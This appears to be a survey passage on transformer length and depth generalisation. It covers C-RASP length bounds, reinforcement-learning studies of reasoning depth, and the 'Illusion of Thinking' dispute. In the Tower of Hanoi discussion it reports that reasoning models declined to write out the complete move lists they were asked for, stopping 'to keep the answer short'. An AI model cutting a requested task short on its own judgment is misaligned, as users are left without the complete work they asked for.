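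2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷s⁶τ²/ε².

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores, L is a measure of the size of the weights, and s is the number of different symbols. Δ is the number of positions after which the position code repeats, and τ is the distance within which relative position matters. Halving the allowed error makes the second term four times as large. The first term can be much larger. When p is 8, it is 65,536 if γ is 0.5 and over 4 billion if γ is 0.25. Izzo and colleagues suspect that the training problems can often be shorter than this term implies.

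A small error in the output matters less when the answer is a number than when it is yes or no, because a yes-or-no answer can flip if the output is close to the threshold. In experiments with numerical outputs, the loss of trained networks levelled off as test inputs grew longer. The plateau was lower when the training inputs were longer and higher when the task was more complex.

Izzo and colleagues also prove a bound on the average error, but only for inputs whose symbols follow similar patterns at all lengths. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because no amount of training on short inputs could help if inputs above a certain length used symbols that never appeared in shorter ones.

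### No computable bound for two layers

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, March 2026) proved that C-RASP has no computable length bound in general, even for programs of depth two. The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a procedure to decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have long known that no such procedure exists.

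The proof turns each equation into a C-RASP program that answers "yes" only to strings that encode a solution. Multiplication is the difficult part. The string

xx zzy ZZY zzy ZZY zzy ZZY

(without the spaces) encodes 2 × 3 = 6, because it has two x's, three y's and six z's. The capitals help the program check that all the blocks have the same size. At every y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's, and at every Y this difference must be zero. The program can check both conditions by counting alone.

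If the equation has no solution, the program always answers "no". If N were computable, we could find out whether the equation has a solution by running the program on every string up to length N, which would solve Hilbert's tenth problem. So although N exists for each program size, it grows faster than any computable function. The same is true for transformers with two or more layers that use fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, since these are equivalent to C-RASP.

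This is consistent with the earlier bounds, because the two-layer programs of Chen and colleagues cannot use fixed constants, such as the four in "at most four more opening than closing brackets", and the transformers of Izzo and colleagues cannot make the abrupt comparisons that C-RASP needs.

Yang and colleagues also found a smaller class that does have a computable bound. In the positive fragment of C-RASP, a program can compare counts, or sums of counts, with a constant but cannot subtract one count from another. It can check whether there are at least 1,000 a's, but not whether there are more a's than b's. This fragment is equivalent to transformers that also round to a fixed precision inside attention. For programs in this fragment, N grows exponentially with program size, and no smaller bound is possible. For example, the short program "there are at least 1,000,000 a's" gives the same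 answers as "always no" on every string with fewer than a million symbols.

Yang and colleagues suggest that such bounds help explain why transformers generalise only partly in experiments. But the bounds describe the worst case in a class, so they do not show that any particular task, such as checking brackets, needs very long training inputs.

### How many strings, and how long

In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (September 2026), Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues showed that an exponential number of training strings is enough for the positive fragment and for one-layer C-RASP. Training on every string up to an exponential length bound would take a doubly exponential number, since the number of strings doubles with each added symbol. But if two programs differ, they differ on some string with a short description, such as "a million a's, then b", so a training set only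 needs the strings with short descriptions.

Their result also helps explain an apparent counterexample to C-RASP's predictions. Parity has no C-RASP program, but a bounded version, which accepts strings with an even number of a's up to 2k, does. The program checks whether the number of a's is 0, or 2, or 4, …, or 2k. Yet networks fail to generalise on this version even when k is moderate. Zetzsche and colleagues note that the program's length grows in proportion to k, so their upper limit on the number of training strings needed grows exponentially with k. By contrast, "there are more than k a's" takes only about log k symbols to write, which gives a limit polynomial in k, and networks generalised almost perfectly on it. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because an upper limit does not show that so many strings are necessary. It does suggest that, as the original conjecture held,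 a program's length matters as well as its existence.

The training sets discussed so far contained every string up to some length, or every string with a short description. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (October 2026), Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn considered random samples instead. They studied transformers with fixed precision throughout and no position codes. As such a transformer reads a string, it passes through a series of stages and can never return to one it has left. So if two of these transformers agree on all strings up to some length C, which depends on their sizes, they agree on every string.

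Random strings of length C rarely go through all the stages. For example, one of Henry and colleagues' tasks is to detect whether a string contains all 15 letters of an alphabet. Only about three in a million random 15-letter strings do, compared with 92% of random 75-letter strings. A network could fit a large set of random 15-letter strings by always answering "no".

Suppose that a learner fits m random strings of length up to K, made from s different symbols. With high probability, its error rate on random strings of any greater length is at most

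[s/(s − 1)] × B/(m × a),

where B depends on the sizes of the transformers involved and a is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. If K is below C, then a is zero and there is no guarantee, however many strings the learner sees. With two symbols and C at 20, a is about one in a million when K is 20 and 56% when K is 40. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 590,000.

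Henry and colleagues checked the pattern with ordinary gradient training over ten seeds, testing at five times the training length. They kept only runs with perfect training accuracy. More complex rules needed more and longer training strings, and a few long strings often worked better than many short ones. They state that their bounds show how the requirements grow but don't yet give realistic numbers for a particular task, mainly because the bounds contain very large constants that depend on the precision.

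### What this means for a tester

A perfect score at twice the training length guarantees correctness at all lengths only if three conditions hold. The network and the governing rule must belong to a class with a known N, the test must reach length N, and it must include enough inputs to distinguish the rule from every alternative in the class. When these conditions hold, the guarantee does not depend on how the network was trained. Such a test can be practical for very small systems, as it was for the networks that Mohsenvand proved correct. For ordinary transformers, the known bounds on N are far too large or cannot be calculated.

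Huang and colleagues' theorem requires less testing but makes more assumptions. The learner must fit every input up to half the tested length, minimise a particular penalty, and have gone beyond an unknown length N₀. An experimenter who trains on random problems up to length 50 and sees no errors at length 100 has not met these conditions.

The theory can still help experimenters design tests. They can write down simple wrong rules that fit the training data, find the shortest inputs on which each differs from the right rule, and include those inputs in the test. For the rule "more 1s than 0s", these would be long strings with nearly equal numbers of 1s and 0s. The results of Henry and colleagues also suggest checking what share of random test strings require the whole procedure.

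### Ideal learners and trained networks

The learner in these theorems picks the simplest rule that fits the data, whereas gradient training adjusts weights step by step and can end with different procedures when only the random seed changes. Picking the simplest rule is often computationally infeasible. Even finding the smallest automaton that fits the data is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists believe none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program may not make a task easy to learn, since a large transformer with random initial weights would probably mix many computations together at first.

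*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the guarantees for C-RASP, and for an extension called C\*-RASP, concern a sequence of transformers that is fitted to longer and longer inputs and converges to one algorithm. But a tester usually has a single network trained on inputs up to a single length.

Negative results carry over to trained networks better than positive ones. If even a learner with perfect data up to some length cannot tell two rules apart, gradient training on a sample of that data has no guarantee of finding the right one, though it might, because training may favour that rule for other reasons. A theorem that an ideal learner succeeds does not guarantee that gradient training will. Yang and colleagues note that trained transformers generalise from length 50 to 150, or from 40 to 500, but get worse at long enough lengths.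 The evidence that C-RASP predicts which tasks transformers generalise on therefore comes from experiments at moderate lengths, and the theorems do not show that its predictions hold at longer ones.

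## Testing language models on deeper problems than they were trained on

To test length generalisation, an experimenter has to know the length of the longest problem in the training data. This is easy for a small network trained from scratch, but the companies behind large language models mostly do not disclose their training data. The experimenter then cannot tell whether a model has trained on thousands of proofs of depth 20 or none.

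In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on two editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The models did worse on the 2025 edition than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better on the 2025 edition. The models may have trained on the 2024 questions, but the experimenters had no way to check.

Some researchers train models on data they control, so they know exactly which test problems are new. Most of these models are small and their tasks are narrow. Other researchers test released models on generated puzzles of increasing size to see where accuracy falls. This works for the largest models, but a fall in accuracy does not show how large the puzzles in the training data were.

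### How much a little training data can matter

Developers usually build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts many problems and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that earned a reward. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled every stage in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, training transformers with 100 million parameters entirely on generated arithmetic stories.

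The generator varies a story's depth, measured by the number of arithmetic operations, separately from its surface context, so the same calculation can be about animals in zoos or teachers in schools. An answer counts as correct only if every step and the final result are right.

In one experiment, the pre-training data included stories with 2 to 20 operations in context A, but only two operations in context B. Reinforcement learning then used both contexts equally, with all numbers of operations. When context B made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, reinforcement learning failed to teach the model that context. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve problems in context B even with 20 operations.

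Reinforcement learning included these depths, so this was not a test of unseen ones. But it shows that a 1% share of very easy problems can determine whether later training succeeds. Someone testing a released model cannot rule out that its training data included such a small share.

### From trained depths to greater ones

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tested depth directly. They pre-trained models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained them further with reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. Their main measure was pass@128, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 128 attempts.

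Before reinforcement learning, pass@128 was close to zero on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised it, so the models generalised to problems with more operations than any they had trained on. Problems within the pre-training range, or far beyond it, were much less useful for training. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only when the problems are slightly too hard for it.

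However, pass@128 is a poor measure of reliability. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128. First-attempt accuracy on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by 4 or 5 points when the reward also depended on the intermediate steps.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) obtained perfect generalisation on a simpler task in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. Each problem has two chains of 12 points joined by arrows. The network receives a starting point and all the arrows in jumbled order, and must name the last point of the starting point's chain. It writes one point at a time and stops when it reaches the end of either chain. It receives a reward only if it stops at the right end.

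A one-layer transformer trained on starting points at most four steps from the end solved every problem in tests with up to 8 and up to 11 steps, by following the arrows one at a time. Each step requires the same operation, which is to find the arrow that leaves the current point and write down where it leads. Both chains always had 12 points and only the starting point moved, so the test problems were no longer than the training problems. The network has separate weights for every possible point and arrow, so it could not read a longer chain.

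They found similar behaviour in a language model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. After reinforcement learning on problems of complexity 1 to 10, the model solved 91.6% of problems of complexity 15. However, its pre-training data is undisclosed and may well have contained similar equations.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies proof depth and the richness of the logic separately. Each problem gives facts, rules and four statements, exactly one of which follows from the facts and rules. The generator builds a proof of every statement, then breaks three of the proofs by removing or altering one fact or rule in each. The simplest logic has only "if … then", and richer ones add "and", "not", "or" and "for all" in turn.

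They applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, using problems of every depth from 1 to D. The number of training steps T needed to reach 90% accuracy on new problems of those depths closely followed

T ∝ D^γ.

The exponent γ was 1.05 with "if … then" alone and 2.60 with the richest logic. Doubling the depth therefore took about twice as much training in the simplest case and six times as much in the richest.

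This relationship concerns depths included in training, and accuracy fell at greater depths. With the richest logic, models trained to depths 12 and 14 were close to guessing at about three times their training depth. The table compares these results with those of Ran-Milo and colleagues. Depth means something different in each task, so the rows show only whether a model went beyond its own training range.

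| Task and model | Greatest depth in training | Test depth | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain, one-layer transformer | 4 | up to 11 | 100 |
| Equations, Qwen2.5 | 10 | 15 | 91.6 |
| Equations, model pre-trained on simpler ones | 17 | 20 | 78.7 |
| Richest logic, Qwen3 | up to 14 | 28 | 40 (guessing: 25) |

Wang and colleagues argue that transformers' difficulties with long reasoning are not fundamental and that better training could overcome them. The amount of training needed grew steadily with depth, which supports this for the depths they trained on. But a model that had learned the governing rule would not need new training for each greater depth, at least until it ran out of capacity.

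Their models' reasoning was mostly sound within the training range. At depth 8, a theorem prover checked one model's statements in traces with correct answers, and 94.6% of the statements followed from the facts and rules. In 89.4% of these traces, the final answer followed from what the model had already stated. On PITA, by contrast, correct answers often came with invalid proofs.

### Why easy problems help

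Training only on the hardest problems can be worse than training on easier ones, even when the test contains only hard problems. When Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 only on equations of complexity 15, it scored 52.9% at that complexity, compared with 96.2% after training on a mixture of complexities 1 to 15. Removing the problems above complexity 10 from the mixture lowered the score much less than removing those below 15. Training only on very easy problems did not work either.

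This happens because the network at first wanders forwards, backwards and between the two chains. If it starts far from the end, it is about equally likely to stop at either end, so a slight improvement in its steps hardly changes its chance of a reward. If it starts one step away, a single correct step earns the reward, and once the network has learned that step, it can repeat it from anywhere.

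Ran-Milo and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified one-layer transformer. Suppose that a share c of the training problems start within a fixed number of steps of the end. Under some further conditions, the training time needed to make every step correct with probability at least 1 − ε grows no faster than

n²/(cε²),

where n is the length of the chains. This holds for any starting point in the test. If every training problem instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the network's behaviour hardly changes until training time grows exponentially with n.

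Wang and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. With a logic of "if … then" and "and", the exponent γ was 2.36 when training used only problems of depth D, 1.70 when it mixed all depths equally, and 1.33 when the depth increased gradually during training. Training only on hard problems was slow but did not fail, perhaps because the model could already solve some of them.

### A strategy that disappears on harder problems

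A model can reason well on problems of the size it was trained on but switch to a worse method on harder ones. Pang and Wang (2026) showed this in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, using functions that turn one string of digits into another. The model receives a function's code and an output, and must find several inputs that produce that output.

For example, suppose a function replaces each digit with its difference from the next one, ignoring the sign. One way to find an input from its output is to choose the first digit and use the output to work out the others, which Pang and Wang call derivation. Another is to guess whole strings and test each one, which they call enumeration. There are 10,000 possible strings of four digits but 10 billion of ten, so enumeration soon becomes impractical.

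Researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters on problems that involved 18 functions, had outputs of 4 to 6 digits and required two answers. On six new functions with problems of the same size, the model scored about 91% and used derivation 85% of the time. It still scored above 80% when it had to find three to six answers. The hardest test used functions whose output is longer or shorter than the input, unlike any in training. Accuracy fell to 6%, and the model used derivation 48% of the time. In most failures, it guessed strings until it reached its token limit.

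Pang and Wang then replaced half of the training problems with ones that have exactly one answer. These were no more similar to the test problems, which still required several answers. The table gives averages over three training runs for the functions that change a string's length.

| Training problems | Correct (%) | Share using derivation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Several answers only | 5.3 | 48.3 |
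| Half with a single answer | 21.7 | 93.3 |

Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, classified the strategies. It agreed with the researchers' labels on 96 of 100 traces, so mislabelling cannot explain the difference.

The change of strategy explains only part of the gain in accuracy. Even if all of the first model's correct answers came from derivation, the method worked about 11% of the time, so using it in 93.3% of cases would have raised accuracy to only about 10%. The second model must also have carried out derivation better, unless the first happened to use it on the harder problems. Pang and Wang also found that a mixture with three single-answer problems for every ordinary one produced even more derivation but lower accuracy, because the model made more mistakes in carrying it out.

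Both models scored 91% or 92% at the trained size, so accuracy there would not have revealed the difference between them. The first model had learned and used a good method in training rather than a shortcut, but it did not use the method reliably enough for it to keep working when the problems changed.

### The claim that reasoning traces are a mirage

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that reasoning traces imitate patterns in the training data and become unreliable even slightly outside it.

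The evidence comes mainly from transformers trained from scratch on short strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further on in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applied in that order, they turn LAMP into YNZC and then NZCY. The networks write the intermediate string before the answer.

After training on three of the four ways to combine two operations, a network answered correctly every time on new strings with those combinations. On the fourth, which moves a letter twice, it got only 0.01% of answers right, though its intermediate steps were all correct and it failed only at the end. In another test, a network trained on the two operations in one order had to apply them in the reverse order. Its intermediate steps were all wrong, but its answers were all right because the order of these operations does not affect the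 result.

Changes in length had similar effects. Networks trained only on strings of four letters failed on strings of three and five, often adding or dropping letters to make four. Networks trained on problems with a fixed number of operations failed when that number changed. Results were similar for networks with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and for two released models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, that the researchers fine-tuned on letter problems.

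These results are good evidence that a network can produce a correct-looking trace without having learned the rule. They are weaker evidence about reasoning traces in general, because the training data was so narrow. With only three combinations, a network could learn that a letter change always follows a move, which was true throughout training. If every string has four letters, a network has no evidence that the length can vary. The RASP-L conjecture predicts length generalisation only when the training data is varied enough to exclude such rules. Zhao, Tan and colleagues found that adding the missing combination as 0.015% of the fine-tuning data was enough for a network to learn it quickly.

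Fine-tuning may also have made the larger models narrower. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 on correct proofs, it scored 97.3% on new problems of that kind, but its average on eight mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 49.4% to 24.1%. Reinforcement learning on the same problems raised that average to 55.7%.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues support their claim with a theorem as well. With probability at least 1 − δ, they state,

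test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ)/(2n)),

where B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 to 1. If every test problem is longer than every training problem, the two distributions have no problems in common and Δ is 1. The upper limit is then at least 2B, twice the largest loss there can be. The theorem is therefore compatible with perfect length generalisation as well as with complete failure.

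Later controlled studies count against the claim in its general form. Ran-Milo and colleagues' one-layer transformer solved problems needing almost three times as many steps as any in training, and wrote out every step correctly. Qwen2.5's performance dropped only modestly from complexity 10 to 15. But the model trained by Pang and Wang behaved much as the claim predicts. How far traces generalise seems to depend on the task and the variety of the training data, so a failure on one narrow task does not show that they fail to generalise on every task.

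### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues, a team at Apple, used four puzzles whose size they could increase while the rules stayed the same:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides. With n of each colour, this takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
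- In River Crossing, n pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be with another person's partner unless their own partner is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all long since superseded. They had to list every move, and a program checked the list. Most had a limit of 64,000 tokens, and each tried every puzzle size 25 times.

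On the smallest puzzles, models that answered without a long reasoning trace matched or outperformed reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

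*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment drafted largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. One objection, about River Crossing, is clearly correct. The boat held three people in all the larger puzzles, but a three-person boat makes the puzzle impossible with six or more pairs. The models' scores of zero on these unsolvable puzzles are therefore not evidence about their reasoning. The mistake does not affect the results for the other three puzzles, or for River Crossing with fewer pairs.

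Another objection concerns the length of the answers. A list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi takes about

10 × (2ⁿ − 1)

tokens. For 12 disks this is about 41,000, and for 13 it is about 82,000, which is over the limit. So failures at 13 disks or more were inevitable. But most models had already failed before nine disks, when the list needs only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen's first version had overestimated the number of tokens, and the corrected one accepts that the limit itself cannot explain these earlier failures.

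Lawsen suggests instead that the models chose to stop. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to keep the answer short. Zvi's *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* quotes remarks on a replication that describe similar behaviour. Above about seven disks, Claude Sonnet stated the algorithm and went straight to the list of moves. The models' output was longest at around 9 to 11 disks, and beyond that they declined to write everything out. This could explain why their reasoning became shorter, but not the lists that contain an illegal move. Even a very low error rate per move would spoil many lists of this length.

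Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for precise figures, but the result suggests that the models could state the rule even when they did not carry it out. However, the standard program appears in many textbooks, so a model could have reproduced it from memory. The program is also the same for 15 disks as for three, so this test no longer measures what happens as the problem grows.

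The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas even a short Blocks World problem can require a search. The Blocks World instructions also asked for the fewest possible moves. Finding a shortest solution is NP-hard, but the checking program accepted any valid solution, so a model that followed the instructions may have attempted a harder problem than it needed to.

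The original experiment is good evidence that these models were unreliable at writing out long solutions, but weak evidence that they did not know the rules, because the scores combine wrong moves, unfinished lists and impossible puzzles. Reporting the three separately would have settled much of the dispute. The scores of zero are also less exact than they look, since 25 failures in 25 attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to 11%.

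### Released models in 2026

Newer models can handle deeper problems, but accuracy still falls with depth in controlled tests. Wang and colleagues gave six released models problems in their richest logic, at depths from 4 to 32. Accuracy was close to chance by depth 8 for GPT-4o, from 2024, and by depth 20 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The reasoning models, which included GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-K2.5, did better on deep problems, but their accuracy fell markedly beyond depth 12. The largest version of Qwen3.5 was still above chance at depth 32.

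These figures are rough because each model answered only 30 problems at each depth. A score of 12 out of 30 has a 95% Wilson interval of 25% to 58%, which barely includes the guessing rate. Deeper problems also contain more text, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that more text lowers accuracy by itself, so the decline may not come from depth alone.

Code tools change what such a test measures. If a model writes a correct program, the size of the problem hardly matters until the program runs out of time or memory. The model can still misread the problem, though. On the CLUTRR stories, for instance, adding a logic program to GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort did not raise its score. A model with tools is the right thing to test if someone just needs an answer, but a test of whether the network itself can apply a rule at any length has to exclude tools.

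The strongest models of late 2026 have improved very rapidly on tests of new problems. One such test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. This is strong evidence that models can work out unfamiliar rules. But the score is an average over a set of puzzles, so it does not show how accuracy changes as one kind of puzzle grows.

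AI systems can also produce very long arguments without errors when a program checks every step. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up about 15,000 pages as written by humans. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote the computer-checked version in 24 days. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991, in the same month, and a version in Lean followed a day later.

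These proofs show that language models can contribute to long, exact reasoning. As with AlphaProof, however, a checker rejects faulty steps, so the finished proofs do not show how often the models made mistakes. A list of finished proofs also omits failed attempts, so it gives no error rate for proofs of any length.
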